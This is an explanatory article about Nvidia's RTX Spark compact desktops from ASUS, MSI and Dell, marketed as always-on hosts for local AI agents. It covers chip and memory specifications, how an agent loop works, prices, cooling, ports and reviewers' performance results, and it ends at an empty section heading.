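# RTX Spark compact desktops and always-on local AI agents

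## What is RTX Spark, and what does a local AI agent ask of a computer?

On 18 November 2026 ASUS, Dell and MSI began selling compact desktops with RTX Spark, Nvidia's family of chips for Windows PCs. A compact desktop, or mini PC, is a computer with a volume of one to two litres and no built-in screen or battery. An RTX Spark chip combines an Arm processor, the type found in nearly all phones, with an Nvidia graphics processor, and the two share the same memory. Laptops with the same chip had gone on sale a month earlier. In its announcement, *NVIDIA RTX Spark Compact Desktops Out Now* (Walker, 2026), Nvidia recommended the desktops for a more specific use, as dedicated machines for "always-on agents".

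An AI agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action, uses software tools and reads the result. "Always-on" means the owner leaves the machine running day and night, so the agent can work or answer while nobody is there. Nvidia also wants the agent to use a local model, which runs on the owner's machine instead of in a data center. Cloud providers usually charge developers by the token, the unit of text a language model reads and writes, often a short word or part of one. Walker argued that a local model avoids those charges and keeps the files it works on inside the PC.

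### From June to November 2026

Nvidia unveiled RTX Spark in Taipei on 1 June 2026. In its press release, Nvidia (2026) promised laptops and compact desktops for the fall, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, summed up the idea as "you ask — and the PC does the work". On 3 September, at the IFA trade fair in Berlin, the company named the first chip N1X and announced two configurations (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia's RTX Spark N1X launches in October for laptops and desktops*). In *Sparks Fly* (2026), a post from the same day, Nvidia also promised compact PCs for October.

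Only the laptops came out that month as planned, going on sale on 16 October at prices from $2,599 (Chiappetta, 2026, *NVIDIA RTX Spark N1X Laptop Benchmarks*). Writing for Nvidia in *Thin, Light and Built for Everything*, Rastogi (2026) listed six makers selling them by 28 October: ASUS, Dell, HP, Lenovo, Microsoft and MSI. Three makers released the first desktops in mid-November, with models from Acer, Gigabyte, HP and Microsoft still to come.

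### The N1X chip

The N1X consists of two pieces of silicon in one package. One is a graphics processor from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, like those in its GeForce RTX 50 graphics cards. The other, which MediaTek designed, holds the processor cores and the connections to storage and other devices, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Officially Enters PC Market* (2026). The full version has 20 processor cores, which Nvidia markets as Grace. Ten are fast, and the other ten use less power. The graphics processor has 6,144 cores, which are small arithmetic units that work in parallel. The GeForce RTX 5070, a desktop graphics card, has the same number.

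Nvidia's NVLink-C2C link connects the two pieces and carries up to 600 gigabytes a second. Android Authority's *NVIDIA’s RTX Spark looks like a PC chip* (2026) reports that this is roughly five times the speed of PCI Express 5, the usual connection between a processor and a separate graphics card, based on Nvidia's figures.

Little of this was new in 2026. Timm's *RTX Spark (N1X) im Test* pointed out that the architecture first appeared in 2025 as the GB10, the chip in Nvidia's DGX Spark, a Linux mini PC for AI developers. Tom's Hardware's *We test the RTX Spark Superchip in Microsoft's Surface Laptop Ultra* described RTX Spark as the GB10 plus a version of Windows on Arm adapted to local agents. Windows on Arm, Microsoft's operating system for Arm processors, must translate programs written for Intel and AMD chips. Published facts about the GB10 are therefore a reasonable guide to the N1X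 where Nvidia hasn't released details, though the memory seems to be slightly faster in the newer machines.

The specification table on Nvidia's product page listed these versions in mid-November. TDP (thermal design power) is the heat, in watts, that a machine's cooling must remove from the chip.

| Sold in | Processor cores | Graphics cores | Unified memory | TDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compact desktops | 20 | 6,144 | up to 128 GB | 140 W |
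| Laptops, full chip | 20 | 6,144 | up to 128 GB | 45–80 W |
| Laptops, smaller chip | 18 | 5,120 | up to 64 GB | 45–80 W |

The "up to" matters because Tom's Hardware reported in September that even the full chip could come with as little as 24 GB, which is too little for the large models in Nvidia's advertising. Reports that month listed only 24 or 32 GB for the smaller chip, so Nvidia has either raised the limit since or gave an incomplete figure at first. Windows Central, in *NVIDIA confirms RTX Spark configurations and availability*, expected the smaller chip to bring laptops closer to $2,000. Barr (2026) reports in *Nvidia’s RTX Spark Desktops Imagine They Can Actually Compete With the Mac* that no compact desktop uses the smaller chip. In June, HotHardware passed on rumors of weaker chips called N1, with 10 or 12 processor cores and a memory connection half as wide, but Nvidia's November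 table listed only the N1X.

### Unified memory and its speed

In an ordinary PC with a graphics card, the processor has one memory and the card has another, which is faster and much smaller. A language model consists mostly of parameters, the numbers set during training, and it runs well only if they fit into the card's memory, which is 12 GB on an RTX 5070. If the model is larger, the software has to keep part of it in the processor's memory, and the connection between the two memories slows the model down.

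Unified memory is one pool that the processor and the graphics processor share. On a 128 GB machine, the graphics processor can work on a model many times larger than an RTX 5070 could hold, as long as enough memory is left for Windows and other programs. Android Authority's writer, who had used a 16 GB Arm laptop for some time, found it "essentially impossible" to run any advanced model on that machine.

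Quantization stores a model's numbers with fewer bits so that the model takes up less memory. At 16 bits each, a common format for finished models, 120 billion parameters take up 240 GB, which no RTX Spark machine could load. At 4 bits each, they take up 60 GB, with some loss of accuracy that depends on the model and the method. Nvidia's claim that RTX Spark can run models with 120 billion parameters depends on quantization.

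Memory capacity determines which models a machine can load. How fast those models generate text depends largely on memory bandwidth, the number of gigabytes per second that the chip can read from memory. Nvidia's specification table doesn't list a bandwidth for the N1X, and the usual estimate, about 300 GB/s, comes from weak sources. Participants in *Spark CPU*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, gave that number, and CPU-Monkey's *NVIDIA N1X*, a database entry from before the launch, lists 301 GB/s. The reported memory specifications do support the estimate. HotHardware reported a 256-bit memory connection, which moves 32 bytes per transfer, and the database lists memory that makes 9.4 billion transfers per second, for a total of just over 300 GB/s. Nvidia's support page lists 273 GB/s for the DGX Spark, which has a connection of the same width.

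Some early reports mistook the 600 GB/s bandwidth of NVLink-C2C, the link between the two halves of the chip, for the memory bandwidth. The forum's users corrected this at the time. A fast link is useful, but it cannot deliver data from memory faster than the memory supplies it.

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia DGX Spark review* compares the GB10's memory bandwidth of 273 GB/s with the RTX 5070's 672 GB/s. A fully equipped N1X machine has about ten times as much memory as that card but reads it at less than half the speed. It can run models that are too large for the card, but it will be slower with any model that fits on both.

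### What the petaflop counts

Nvidia advertises RTX Spark with "up to 1 petaflop of AI performance", which is a million billion arithmetic operations a second. The figure applies to FP4, a format in which each number has only 4 bits and so can take at most sixteen values. It is also a theoretical peak that assumes sparsity, as Nvidia acknowledges in a footnote to the DGX Spark's specifications. This feature lets the chip skip multiplications by zero if half of the model's parameters are zeros in a prescribed pattern. Most models that people download lack this pattern, and without it the peak falls to about half a petaflop. The footnote concerns the GB10, but the N1X has the same number of graphics cores and the same advertised petaflop, so the same caveat very likely applies to it.

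Even the halved figure is a poor guide to how fast a model generates text. A language model normally generates one token at a time, and the chip must read the parameters from memory again for each one. A model with 30 billion parameters stored at 4 bits each occupies 15 GB. If it uses all of them for every token, each reading takes 50 milliseconds at 300 GB/s, which limits the model to 20 tokens a second. The arithmetic takes roughly two operations per parameter, or about a tenth of a millisecond per token at half a petaflop, so the graphics cores spend nearly all their time waiting for data. Doubling the bandwidth would therefore nearly double the speed, while doubling the petaflops would barely change it. Mixture-of-experts models generate text faster because they use only a small part of their parameters for each token, so the chip has less to read.

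When a model reads a long document, by contrast, all of the tokens are available from the start, so the chip can process hundreds or thousands of them each time it goes through the parameters. Arithmetic speed then becomes the limit, so a powerful graphics processor helps. This matters more for agents than for chatbots because agents read much more.

### An agent's loop

In June Nvidia described personal agents as programs that work in a user's applications, automate repetitive processes and manage multi-step tasks. One of its examples in *Sparks Fly* is a "Sunday Reset", in which Hermes Agent, an open-source agent from the company Nous Research, sorts a crowded inbox into what needs attention now, what can wait and what the user can skip.

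For example, a small business owner might leave forty invoices in a folder one evening and ask an agent to rename each file by supplier and date, enter each amount in a spreadsheet and report any duplicates.

1. The agent program sends the model the request, together with a list of tools: list a folder, open a file, rename a file, add a row to a spreadsheet.
2. The model writes a short text that names a tool and what to use it on. Here the first is a request to list the folder.
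3. The program runs the tool and appends the result, forty file names, to the text so far. The model itself never touches the files.
4. The model reads the addition and writes its next request, which is to open the first invoice.

The program repeats the last three steps until the model writes that the work is done or the program reaches a limit on time or the number of steps. With three tool calls for each invoice, the job takes about 120 rounds.

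The text grows with every round. If each invoice runs to 1,000 tokens, and the requests and results add another hundred, the text is well past 40,000 tokens after forty invoices. A model that reread everything each round would read between two and three million tokens in total. To avoid this, the software keeps the intermediate results of earlier reading in memory and processes only what is new. These stored results can take up gigabytes on top of the parameters, and they grow with the text, so an agent can need much more memory than a chatbot running the same model. Nvidia's boldest claim is that RTX Spark can meet both demands at once, running a model with 120 billion parameters on a text of up to a million tokens.

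The model also has to read its input before it writes anything. In the invoice job, it reads a thousand tokens to write a file name and one row of figures. A contract, a long web page or a file of program code can add tens of thousands of tokens in a single round. Georgi Gerganov, the founder of llama.cpp, a popular program for running local models, singled out "context processing" when he praised RTX Spark laptops in Nvidia's June press release. He was speaking as a launch partner, but the chip's arithmetic should help most with this part of the work.

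Writing speed matters less when nobody is waiting. The model in the earlier example writes 20 tokens a second, so 120 rounds of 100 tokens each take ten minutes to write. Many current models write out long reasoning before they act. If that brings each round to 1,000 tokens, the writing takes an hour and 40 minutes, which would be tiresome to wait for during the day but makes no difference if the job runs overnight.

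The computer has to stay awake because the loop stops when it sleeps. A laptop normally sleeps when its owner closes the lid, and it leaves the house with its owner. Barr also contrasted portable PCs, which have limited power, with desktops, which can stay on at home. Laptops can still run agents for long stretches, and Rastogi described a setting that lets users divide the graphics processor between the program they are using and an agent in the background. A machine that runs only the agent has less need for this.

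Not every always-on agent needs a large chip. The program that runs the loop needs little computing power, so a cheap old PC can keep it going all night if the model runs in a data center. The memory and graphics processor are there to run a local model. Nvidia expects owners to use both local and cloud models. Walker described Switchyard, a tool in Hermes that sends everyday tasks to the local model and harder reasoning to one in the cloud. The more work goes to the cloud, the less an owner benefits from the machine's expensive memory and graphics processor.

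## Which compact desktops went on sale, at what price, and for what use?

ASUS, Dell and MSI each started with one model. All three use the full N1X chip, the only version Nvidia offers for desktops, so buyers mainly have to compare memory, storage and price. Nvidia's announcement gave no prices, so those below come from a shop listing and the trade press.

| Machine | Memory | Storage | Price | Availability |
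|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASUS ProArt GR1X | 64 or 128 GB | 1 or 2 TB with 64 GB | $4,999.99 with 64 GB and 2 TB; none shown for 128 GB on launch day | US shops from 18 November |
| MSI EdgeMesa N AI+ | 64 or 128 GB | 4 TB with 128 GB | £4,099 with 64 GB, £6,999 with 128 GB (unconfirmed) | From 18 November |
| Dell XPS RTX Spark Desktop | Up to 128 GB | Not established | Not established | From 18 November |

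### ASUS, MSI and Dell

The GR1X is a square box 15 cm wide and 5 cm high. On launch day, Amazon's US site listed a black unit with 64 GB of memory and a 2 TB drive for $4,999.99, according to Tech Stories Online's *ASUS ProArt GR1X … Mini PC Listed on Amazon US* (2026), a post on a site that earns commission on Amazon sales. ASUS also sells the 64 GB model with a 1 TB drive, presumably for less. The post reports that ASUS gives the memory bandwidth as 300 GB/s, which is missing from Nvidia's specification table but matches the estimate on Nvidia's developer forum.

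The ASUS ProArt GR1X desktop seems to have been delayed by a month. ASUS opened pre-orders for its RTX Spark machines on 7 October and promised "availability from October 16" for a family that included the GR1X (ASUS, 2026). On 13 October, Amir (2026) reported in *Asus ProArt GR1X joins a crowded RTX Spark field* that the desktop still had no price and only a rough shipping window.

MSI's EdgeMesa N AI+ is slightly larger, at 1.3 liters. Its two prices come from a single report, *MSI EdgeMesa N AI+* (2026), on the small Hungarian site HardverFokusz.hu, which doesn't name its source. The prices are in pounds, so they probably come from British publicity. In September the site had described a version with 128 GB and a 4 TB drive, but MSI had not yet announced a price or date for it.

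The higher figure is at least plausible. Around the start of December, the British retailer Scan was asking £7,499.99 for MSI's EdgeXpert, a mini PC with the older GB10 chip, 128 GB of memory and 4 TB of storage (Scan's *MSI EdgeXpert 128GB NVIDIA GB10 DGX-Based 4TB Desktop AI Supercomputer*). British shop prices normally include 20 percent value-added tax, while American ones leave out sales tax, so converting the currency isn't enough to make the MSI and ASUS prices comparable.

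Dell's machine is the least documented of the three. Walker listed Dell among the makers with a desktop on sale but gave no model name, price or memory options. The model name had already appeared in June in *Dell's new XPS RTX Spark Desktop*, where Allan (2026) suggested that the machine could tempt buyers away from Apple's Mac Studio, a compact desktop that Apple was struggling to keep in stock.

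### Desktops still to come, and Lenovo

Walker described the desktops from Acer, Gigabyte, HP and Microsoft as "coming soon" but gave no dates. Microsoft's desktop is the Surface RTX Spark Dev Box. Washenko (2026) reported in *Acer shows off its AI desktop future with the RTX Spark design* that Acer showed its model on 2 September. HP's model is the OmniDesk mini PC, which Notebookcheck's *Asus reveals pro-grade Mac Studio rival mini PC* (2026) called a direct competitor to the ASUS machine.

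Lenovo is missing from both of Walker's lists. Of the six companies selling RTX Spark laptops by late October, it is the only one with no desktop either on sale or on Nvidia's list of coming models. Lenovo was one of eight partners in June, according to Ars Technica's *Nvidia RTX Spark comes to Windows PCs* (2026), but that list covered laptops and compact desktops together, so a company could be on it for laptops alone. Lenovo may never have planned a desktop, or it may have dropped or delayed one without saying so.

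### Which memory sizes buyers could get

ASUS offers the GR1X with 64 or 128 GB, but the smaller size was easier to buy in the United States on the first day. ASUS's announcement of 18 November, reprinted in TechPowerUp's *ASUS Announces Availability of the ProArt GR1X*, directed American buyers mostly to 64 GB units at its own online shop, Best Buy, Central Computers and Micro Center. Amazon had pages for two 128 GB units that day, one silver and one black, but Tech Stories Online found no price on either. The Hungarian report gave prices for both MSI sizes but no information about stock.

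Memory size matters because ASUS, in the same announcement, repeated Nvidia's claim about models with 120 billion parameters and texts of up to a million tokens. Even at 4 bits per parameter, such a model takes up 60 GB, leaving almost nothing on a 64 GB machine for Windows, the agent program and a long text. The claim therefore describes the 128 GB version, but most of the units in ASUS's list of shops had 64 GB. ASUS had been more careful in its October release, where it said that the size of usable models depends on quantization, the length of the text and "available system memory".

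A 64 GB machine has plenty of room for smaller models. But buyers have to choose how much memory they want at purchase, because it comes installed and anyone who outgrows it will almost certainly need another computer. Storage is easier to expand, at least on the GR1X, which has a second slot and accepts up to 4 TB in total.

### Why 128 GB costs so much more

If the reported MSI prices are right, the version with 128 GB of memory costs £2,900, or 71 percent, more than the 64 GB version. Both have the same processor and graphics cores, and HardverFokusz.hu described memory as the main difference between them. Some of the extra money may pay for a larger drive, but if all of it paid for memory, each additional gigabyte would cost about £45.

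Prices of at least some machines with this much memory rose steeply during 2026. The price history in MagicPrices' *MSI EdgeXpert-32SEU GB10 128 GB LPDDR5x-SDRAM 4 TB SSD DGX OS* lists the EdgeXpert at £3,655.78 on 1 June, after three months between about £3,550 and £3,950. Six months later Scan was charging more than twice as much. These prices come from different sellers, but shops' prices for the same computer don't ordinarily differ that much. A shortage of memory chips would explain the rise and would also make the larger EdgeMesa expensive, but this is an inference, because neither listing gives a cause.

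The price of another MSI computer suggests that the cost of memory isn't the whole explanation. The Pro Max Edge AI+ has an AMD chip and 128 GB of the same type of memory. It cost £4,499 at the beginning of October (Wilson, *MSI’s Pro Max Edge AI+ mini PC now available in UK*) and £4,799.99 by 23 October (Scan, *MSI PRO MAX EDGE AI+ 11M AMD Ryzen AI+ 395*). At £45 a gigabyte, 128 GB of memory would cost about £5,800, more than that entire computer. MSI may have built its AMD machines with memory it bought earlier and more cheaply, and they have a smaller drive than the 128 GB EdgeMesa described in September. Even so, part of the £2,900 probably reflects how much MSI expects people to pay for a machine that can load the largest models.

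### The makers' case for an always-on machine

Nvidia's first argument for a separate desktop is that it "can keep agents and scheduled tasks running", as Walker wrote, while its owner is out with a laptop or using it for something else. Walker's examples include generating images or other material for a project and processing long renders, in which the computer calculates the finished frames of a 3D scene. Neither strictly needs an agent. Long before language models, an artist who started a render at night needed a computer that stayed on until morning. With an agent, the machine could also choose the next step itself when the render finishes or fails.

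Walker also cited cost and privacy, but qualified both claims. The savings apply only to tasks that run locally, and only "locally processed" code and files stay on the PC. These limits matter because the same post promotes Switchyard, which sends harder tasks to the cloud. In November, ASUS wrote more bluntly that user data "stays on the desk" because nothing goes to the cloud. In the next paragraph, it wrote that users can run each task locally, in the cloud or in a mixture of the two, so its first statement holds only for people who always choose the local option.

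ASUS had set out the economic argument more fully in October. A business that rents models in the cloud pays a bill that varies with use, while one that owns a machine has paid for a fixed amount of computing and can repeat or discard as much work as it likes. ASUS presented this as predictability, which is a weaker claim than saying the machine is cheaper. It also argued that owners gain control because they can choose the model, change how it behaves and connect it to their own programs. In the same release, Dillon Rolnick, chief executive of Nous Research, an ASUS partner that makes Hermes Agent, spoke of intelligence "you can truly own, rather than simply rent". ASUS conceded that cloud services remain valuable for the most advanced models and for short bursts of heavy work.

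MSI markets its machine more toward offices. According to TweakPC's *EdgeMesa N AI+* (2026), which summarizes a press release, MSI described it as a personal AI server for the desk and a basis for always-on assistants. MSI emphasized retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a collection of documents for relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the user's question. A small law firm, for example, could let its staff ask about old contracts without sending the contracts to an outside company. MSI also named automatic document processing, voice control and image recognition among the typical uses.

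Several of these jobs justify leaving a computer on better than personal errands do. If five people in an office send questions to one machine, it has to be available whenever any of them is working. But someone who wants an inbox sorted once a week could start the job on a laptop before lunch.

Both manufacturers connect round-the-clock use to cooling and say their machines can handle 140 watts. ASUS went furthest in naming, putting "Agent Computer" and "24/7 AI" in the GR1X's Amazon title.

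### How the makers promoted the laptops

In June, publicity for the laptops led with the features people usually want in a laptop. Ars Technica quoted a description of "slim Windows laptops with all-day battery life and premium displays", while the desktops were called only "compact desktop PCs". TweakTown described a 4K screen on the larger ASUS laptop, the ProArt P16, and a 3K screen on the P14, along with a set of creative programs. For the mini PC, it highlighted memory, cooling, fast wired networking and room for expansion.

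Agents were part of the laptops' promotion too. In its June release, ASUS introduced the laptops and the mini PC together as "purpose-built for personal agents" (ASUS, 2026). Windows Central's *ASUS ProArt P16 and P14 N1X bring workstation‑class power* connected the two laptops with what Microsoft called a new wave of agents. In October ASUS put all three machines under the heading "Built for local agentic AI". It also bundled Google AI services with some of its laptops, which fits poorly with a message about independence from the cloud.

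Most of the claims about what the machines could do also applied to both laptops and desktops. According to Tech Edition's *ASUS brings NVIDIA RTX Spark to ProArt laptops and Mini PC*, ASUS promised that its RTX Spark systems, including the desktop, could render 3D scenes of more than 90 GB, edit 12K video, run a 120-billion-parameter model and play big-budget games at over 100 frames a second. As late as 10 October, Lilly (2026) still presented the desktop as a games machine in *ASUS ProArt GR1X RTX Spark Mini PCs Promise Powerful, Efficient Gaming*. Even Walker's post for the desktop launch devotes much of its length to Adobe programs and the 3D program Blender, which also run on the laptops.

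The intended uses of the laptops and desktops therefore differ mostly in emphasis. On its product page, NVIDIA says the laptops "last all day" and the desktops "run agents around the clock", but it also recommends the desktops for games and creative work, and personal agents for any RTX Spark PC. ASUS had announced its desktop's size, cooling, networking and maximum memory in June, so the November message about an always-on home for agents described hardware it had already presented to developers and creators.

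The desktops differ more clearly from the laptops in price and memory. At pre-order, the laptops ranged from $2,599 for Microsoft's Surface Laptop Ultra to $3,799 for Dell's XPS 16 (Hunt, 2026, *Planning to buy an RTX Spark laptop?*). The ASUS laptops also started at $2,599, with up to 128 GB of memory available (Stout, *ASUS ProArt P16, P14 RTX Spark*). The GR1X on Amazon cost about $1,200 more than the XPS 16, despite having no screen, keyboard or battery. This comparison probably makes the laptops look like better value than they are, because some RTX Spark configurations have as little as 24 GB, while the ASUS and MSI desktops start at 64 GB. Hunt and Bowden (2026), in *I tested NVIDIA’s RTX Spark in an ASUS mini PC*, weighed the desktop's extra performance against a "significantly higher price", and Bithrey (2026), in *Asus's Nvidia RTX Spark mini PC impressed me*, also counted the price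 against it.

Nvidia's argument about the traveling laptop also assumes that the buyer owns, or will buy, a second computer. That computer doesn't need an RTX Spark chip, because if the agent and its model run at home, any cheap laptop or phone with an internet connection can send the agent instructions and collect the results. A customer persuaded by the case for the desktop has less reason to buy one of Nvidia's laptops for agents, but may still want one for its screen, battery or games.

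## How do the desktops differ from the laptops in design and measured performance?

The desktops have the same N1X chip and permitted memory sizes as the better-equipped laptops, and run the same Windows on Arm. *MSI EdgeMesa N AI+ mit Nvidia RTX Spark im Test*, Timm's review for the German site ComputerBase, names only one difference beyond obvious ones such as the screen and battery, which is that Nvidia lets the chip use up to 140 W in a desktop and up to 80 W in a laptop.

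A program that doesn't work on Windows on Arm will therefore fail on both the desktops and the laptops. In *MSI EdgeMesa N AI+ review*, Kampman (2026) asked readers of Tom's Hardware how much they were "willing to give up for Windows", and laptop buyers face the same question.

### What the higher power limit can achieve

Timm reports that Nvidia expects the higher limit to provide up to 15 percent more performance. That may seem little for 75 percent more power, but it is close to what the physics of chips would suggest. A chip does more work per second when its clock runs faster, and a faster clock usually needs a higher voltage. The power it consumes is roughly

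P = C × V² × f

where f is the clock frequency, V is the voltage and C depends on the chip's design and how busy it is. If the voltage has to rise in proportion to the frequency, power grows with the cube of the frequency. A chip with 1.75 times as much power can then run only about 1.2 times as fast, because 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 is about 1.73. This is a rough rule. Every chip also has a maximum clock speed, and extra power is useless once it gets there.

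If both machines run at their power limits and the desktop is 1.2 times as fast, the desktop uses about 46 percent more energy than the laptop for the same job.

Laptops also differ from one another in their power limits, which range from 45 to 80 W in Nvidia's specifications. The highest laptop limit is about 1.8 times the lowest, and the desktop's 140 W is about 1.8 times the highest laptop limit. A 45 W laptop could therefore trail an 80 W laptop by about as much as the 80 W laptop trails a desktop. Buyers can't tell from the name N1X which limit a laptop has.

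The processor and the graphics processor share a single power limit. This is rarely a problem with a single agent, because the model and its tools take turns. But if the owner is editing video while an agent works in the background, both processors are busy at once, and a desktop has more power to divide between them.

### Why heat slows long jobs more than short ones

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. At first the metal around the chip absorbs much of this heat, so for a while the chip can use more power than its fans could keep cool indefinitely. Once the chip reaches its maximum safe temperature, it throttles, lowering its clock speed and voltage until it produces no more heat than the fans can remove.

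Suppose a laptop's chip runs at 80 W, its fans can remove only 60 W, and its cooling system contains 200 grams of copper. The surplus 20 W warms the copper by one degree Celsius about every four seconds. If the chip starts 40 degrees below its temperature limit, it reaches that limit in about two and a half minutes. It must then drop to 60 W, which by the cube rule makes it about 9 percent slower. A real machine would take longer to heat up because warmer metal loses heat faster, but the pattern would be the same. A request for a single picture would finish before the chip slows down, but an eight-hour job would run almost entirely at the lower speed.

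The figures in this example are invented, and a well-built N1X laptop may hold its limit for hours. The first laptop tests did not settle this. Zac Bowden spent a week with a Surface Laptop Ultra for Windows Central's *I tested RTX Spark, and here's what I learned*, published on 15 October, but under the embargo that article could not cover battery life or thermal performance.

Thin cases make cooling harder. ASUS's ProArt P16 laptop is 12.9 mm thick and its P14 is 13.9 mm, according to Yanko Design's *ASUS ProArt Just Closed the Gap Between a Laptop and a Workstation* (2026). The GR1X desktop is 51 mm thick, which leaves room for deeper fans and taller cooling fins. It weighs 1.48 kg, the same as the P14, but has no screen, keyboard or battery, so more of its weight can probably go to metal that absorbs and spreads heat.

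### The cooling systems and the claim of round-the-clock work

The GR1X has two fans and four heat pipes. A heat pipe is a sealed tube containing a little liquid, which evaporates next to the chip, condenses at the cooler end and flows back. The EdgeMesa has two fans, heat pipes and a vapor chamber, which is a flat version of a heat pipe that spreads heat over a wider area. ASUS's announcement, which TechPowerUp reprinted, also lists 218 fan blades and 57 fins, but those figures don't show how hot or loud the machine gets.

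In a press release excerpted in Hartware's *MSI stellt Details zur EdgeMesa N AI+ Serie vor* (2026), MSI said its system holds a steady 140 W and lets agents run reliably around the clock. It repeated the argument in a paid article on ComputerBase, published at the same time as that site's own test of the machine. ASUS wrote that its cooling lets the GR1X "stay on 24/7 as an agent host".

Staying on is different from working hard, and ASUS confuses the two in its claim. Almost any computer can stay on all day, including a laptop set not to sleep. An agent waiting for a message gives the chip almost nothing to do, so the machine produces little heat. Better cooling helps when the work itself goes on for hours, such as a long render, a large batch of images or a queue of documents from a whole office. An owner whose agent sorts the mail for ten minutes each morning would gain very little from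 a 140 W limit.

### Network, ports and drives

The desktops have more room for ports than thin laptops do. The details below come from ASUS's announcement, Timm's review, Notebookcheck's *ProArt GR1X* (2026) and Hartware's *MSI stellt auf der COMPUTEX 2026 den EdgeMesa N AI+ Mini-PC* (2026), which contains MSI's first description of its machine.

| | ASUS ProArt GR1X | MSI EdgeMesa N AI+ |
|---|---|---|
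| Volume | About 1.15 liters | 1.3 liters |
| Wired network | 10 gigabits a second | 10 gigabits a second |
| USB-C | Four ports at 20 gigabits a second, one of which takes the power supply | Three display outputs at 20 gigabits a second |
| HDMI | One | One |
| Displays | Up to four | Up to four |
| Drive slots | Two | One, for drives up to 42 mm long |

Ten-gigabit Ethernet could move a 60 GB model across an office network in about 48 seconds, compared with eight minutes over the one-gigabit connection that most homes and small offices have. The machine at the other end and the equipment in between need to be equally fast, and the owner's internet connection still limits downloads from the internet. The extra speed makes no difference to the agent's ordinary traffic, because instructions and answers are short text. An unattended machine probably benefits more from having a cable at all,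 since a wired connection drops out less often than Wi-Fi.

Bithrey, who reviewed the GR1X for TechRadar, criticized its "odd port selection". One reason may be that ASUS lists no USB-A port, the older rectangular type that many keyboards, mice and memory sticks still need. The power supply also uses one of the four USB-C ports, leaving three for other devices. Timm found every port at the back of the MSI, which suits a machine left untouched for weeks but is awkward for someone who often plugs in a camera or an external drive.

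MSI's single drive slot is behind a panel on the underside. Timm had to remove only four screws to reach it, though MSI puts a seal over one of them. The slot takes drives up to 42 mm long, about half the length of the most common type, and Timm found none of that length on sale with more than 4 TB. This mostly affects buyers of the 64 GB EdgeMesa, which comes with a 1 TB drive.

A fast drive is of little benefit to an always-on agent. ASUS advertises support for PCIe 5.0 drives in the GR1X, but at least one version sold in the US has a PCIe 4.0 drive. That drive can load a 60 GB model in roughly ten seconds. On a machine that never sleeps, the model could then stay in memory for weeks if the program keeps it there.

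### No screen and no battery

A compact desktop needs a monitor and a keyboard, at least for the first setup. After that, the owner can operate it from another computer. Windows includes Remote Desktop for this, but only the Pro edition accepts incoming connections. Timm's MSI came with Windows 11 Pro, and so does at least one GR1X version in ASUS's list of shops.

The battery is a more important difference. MSI's RTX Spark laptop, the Prestige N16 Flip AI+, has a 99.9 watt-hour battery, according to Hartware's *MSI und NVIDIA stellen auf der COMPUTEX 2026 MSIs ersten Laptop* (2026). If the chip used 80 W, the battery would last less than an hour and a quarter, because the screen and other parts also need power. If the whole laptop used only 15 W, the battery would last more than six hours. An agent on a laptop can therefore work through a short power cut. The router will probably lose power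 too, but a local model can keep renaming files or reading documents without an internet connection.

On a desktop, even a brief power cut can end the agent's job. The agent loses whatever its program hasn't saved to the drive, and it may leave a file half written or a folder half sorted. An owner can prevent this with an uninterruptible power supply, a box with a battery that sits between the wall socket and the computer. Running a machine for ten minutes at 180 W takes 30 watt-hours, less than a third of the capacity of MSI's laptop battery.

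Notebookcheck reported that the GR1X takes 180 W through USB-C. That leaves 40 W above the chip's limit for the drive, fans, network and attached devices. Many laptop chargers have the same plug but supply only 65 or 100 W, so they can't replace the GR1X's own. The USB-C plug also has no latch, so accidentally knocking it out will switch the agent off.

Laptop batteries age faster when they stay fully charged and warm, as they do when a laptop runs an agent day and night on mains power. Many laptops have a setting that stops charging at about 80 percent to reduce this wear. Desktops don't have this problem because they have no battery.

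### What the reviewers found

Timm's test was the most direct comparison of the two designs. It compared the EdgeMesa, with 128 GB of memory and a 4 TB drive, to the ASUS ProArt P16, the laptop ComputerBase had tested in October, in AI, ordinary applications and games. The two machines use the same chip but come from different makers and have different cooling, so any gap between them reflects both the power limit and how well each company built its machine. The estimate of up to 15 percent that Timm reported came from Nvidia.

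In their Windows Central review of the GR1X, Hunt and Bowden reported a larger gain for one task, AI image generation, which ran nearly 22 percent faster. The comparison was presumably with an RTX Spark laptop, since they wanted to learn how much "extra wattage and cooling" would improve the chip. At that rate, a batch of images that takes an hour on the laptop would take about 49 minutes on the desktop.

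The 22 percent difference is higher than Nvidia's estimate but plausible, since the cube rule predicts about 20 percent for a step from 80 to 140 W. A laptop that ran below 80 W, because its maker set a lower limit or because it became too hot, would fall further behind. Image generation also favors the desktop because it keeps the graphics processor busy nearly all the time, whereas a manufacturer's "up to" figure may cover a wider mix of programs. The result comes from one task on one desktop, so it may not hold elsewhere.

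The other reviews broadly agree. Bithrey found the GR1X's graphics faster than those of any laptop version. Chiappetta (2026), in *MSI EdgeMesa N AI+ Review*, praised the "serious horsepower" MSI had fitted into a small case. In their headline, Hunt and Bowden mention "one design flaw" that had the reviewer thinking twice, but they do not specify it there.

### Why agents gain less than image generators

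An image generator typically turns random noise into a picture over multiple passes. Each pass does a lot of arithmetic with every parameter read from memory, so generation speed depends mainly on the graphics processor, and a higher power limit helps. The same is true of much 3D rendering, and of a language model while it processes a long document.

Memory bandwidth limits how fast a language model generates text, and the desktops have no known bandwidth advantage over the laptops. A model that generates 20 tokens a second on a laptop should run at about the same speed on a desktop.

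An agent both reads and writes, so how much it gains from a desktop depends on the job. Suppose a model on a laptop reads 1,000 tokens a second and writes 20, and on a desktop it reads 1.2 times as fast but writes at the same speed. The two jobs below differ only in how much the model reads and writes.

| Job | Reading | Writing | Time on laptop | Time on desktop | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
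| Rename and record 40 invoices | 44,000 tokens | 12,000 tokens | 10 min 44 s | 10 min 37 s | 1 percent |
| Answer one short question about each of 100 contracts | 500,000 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 9 min 10 s | 7 min 47 s | 15 percent |

In the invoice job described earlier, the model gives short replies. If it wrote out long reasoning before each action, the saving would shrink to almost nothing. The contract job gains much more because the model spends nine-tenths of its time reading. These speeds are assumptions, and counting the time the tools take would reduce both percentages.

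This weakens the makers' argument that a higher power limit makes the desktops especially suitable for agents. Generating images all night is a good reason to want 140 W, but an agent that mostly generates text, including code, email and its own reasoning, would take nearly the same time on a laptop with the same chip and enough memory, provided the laptop stayed awake.

### Power draw and noise

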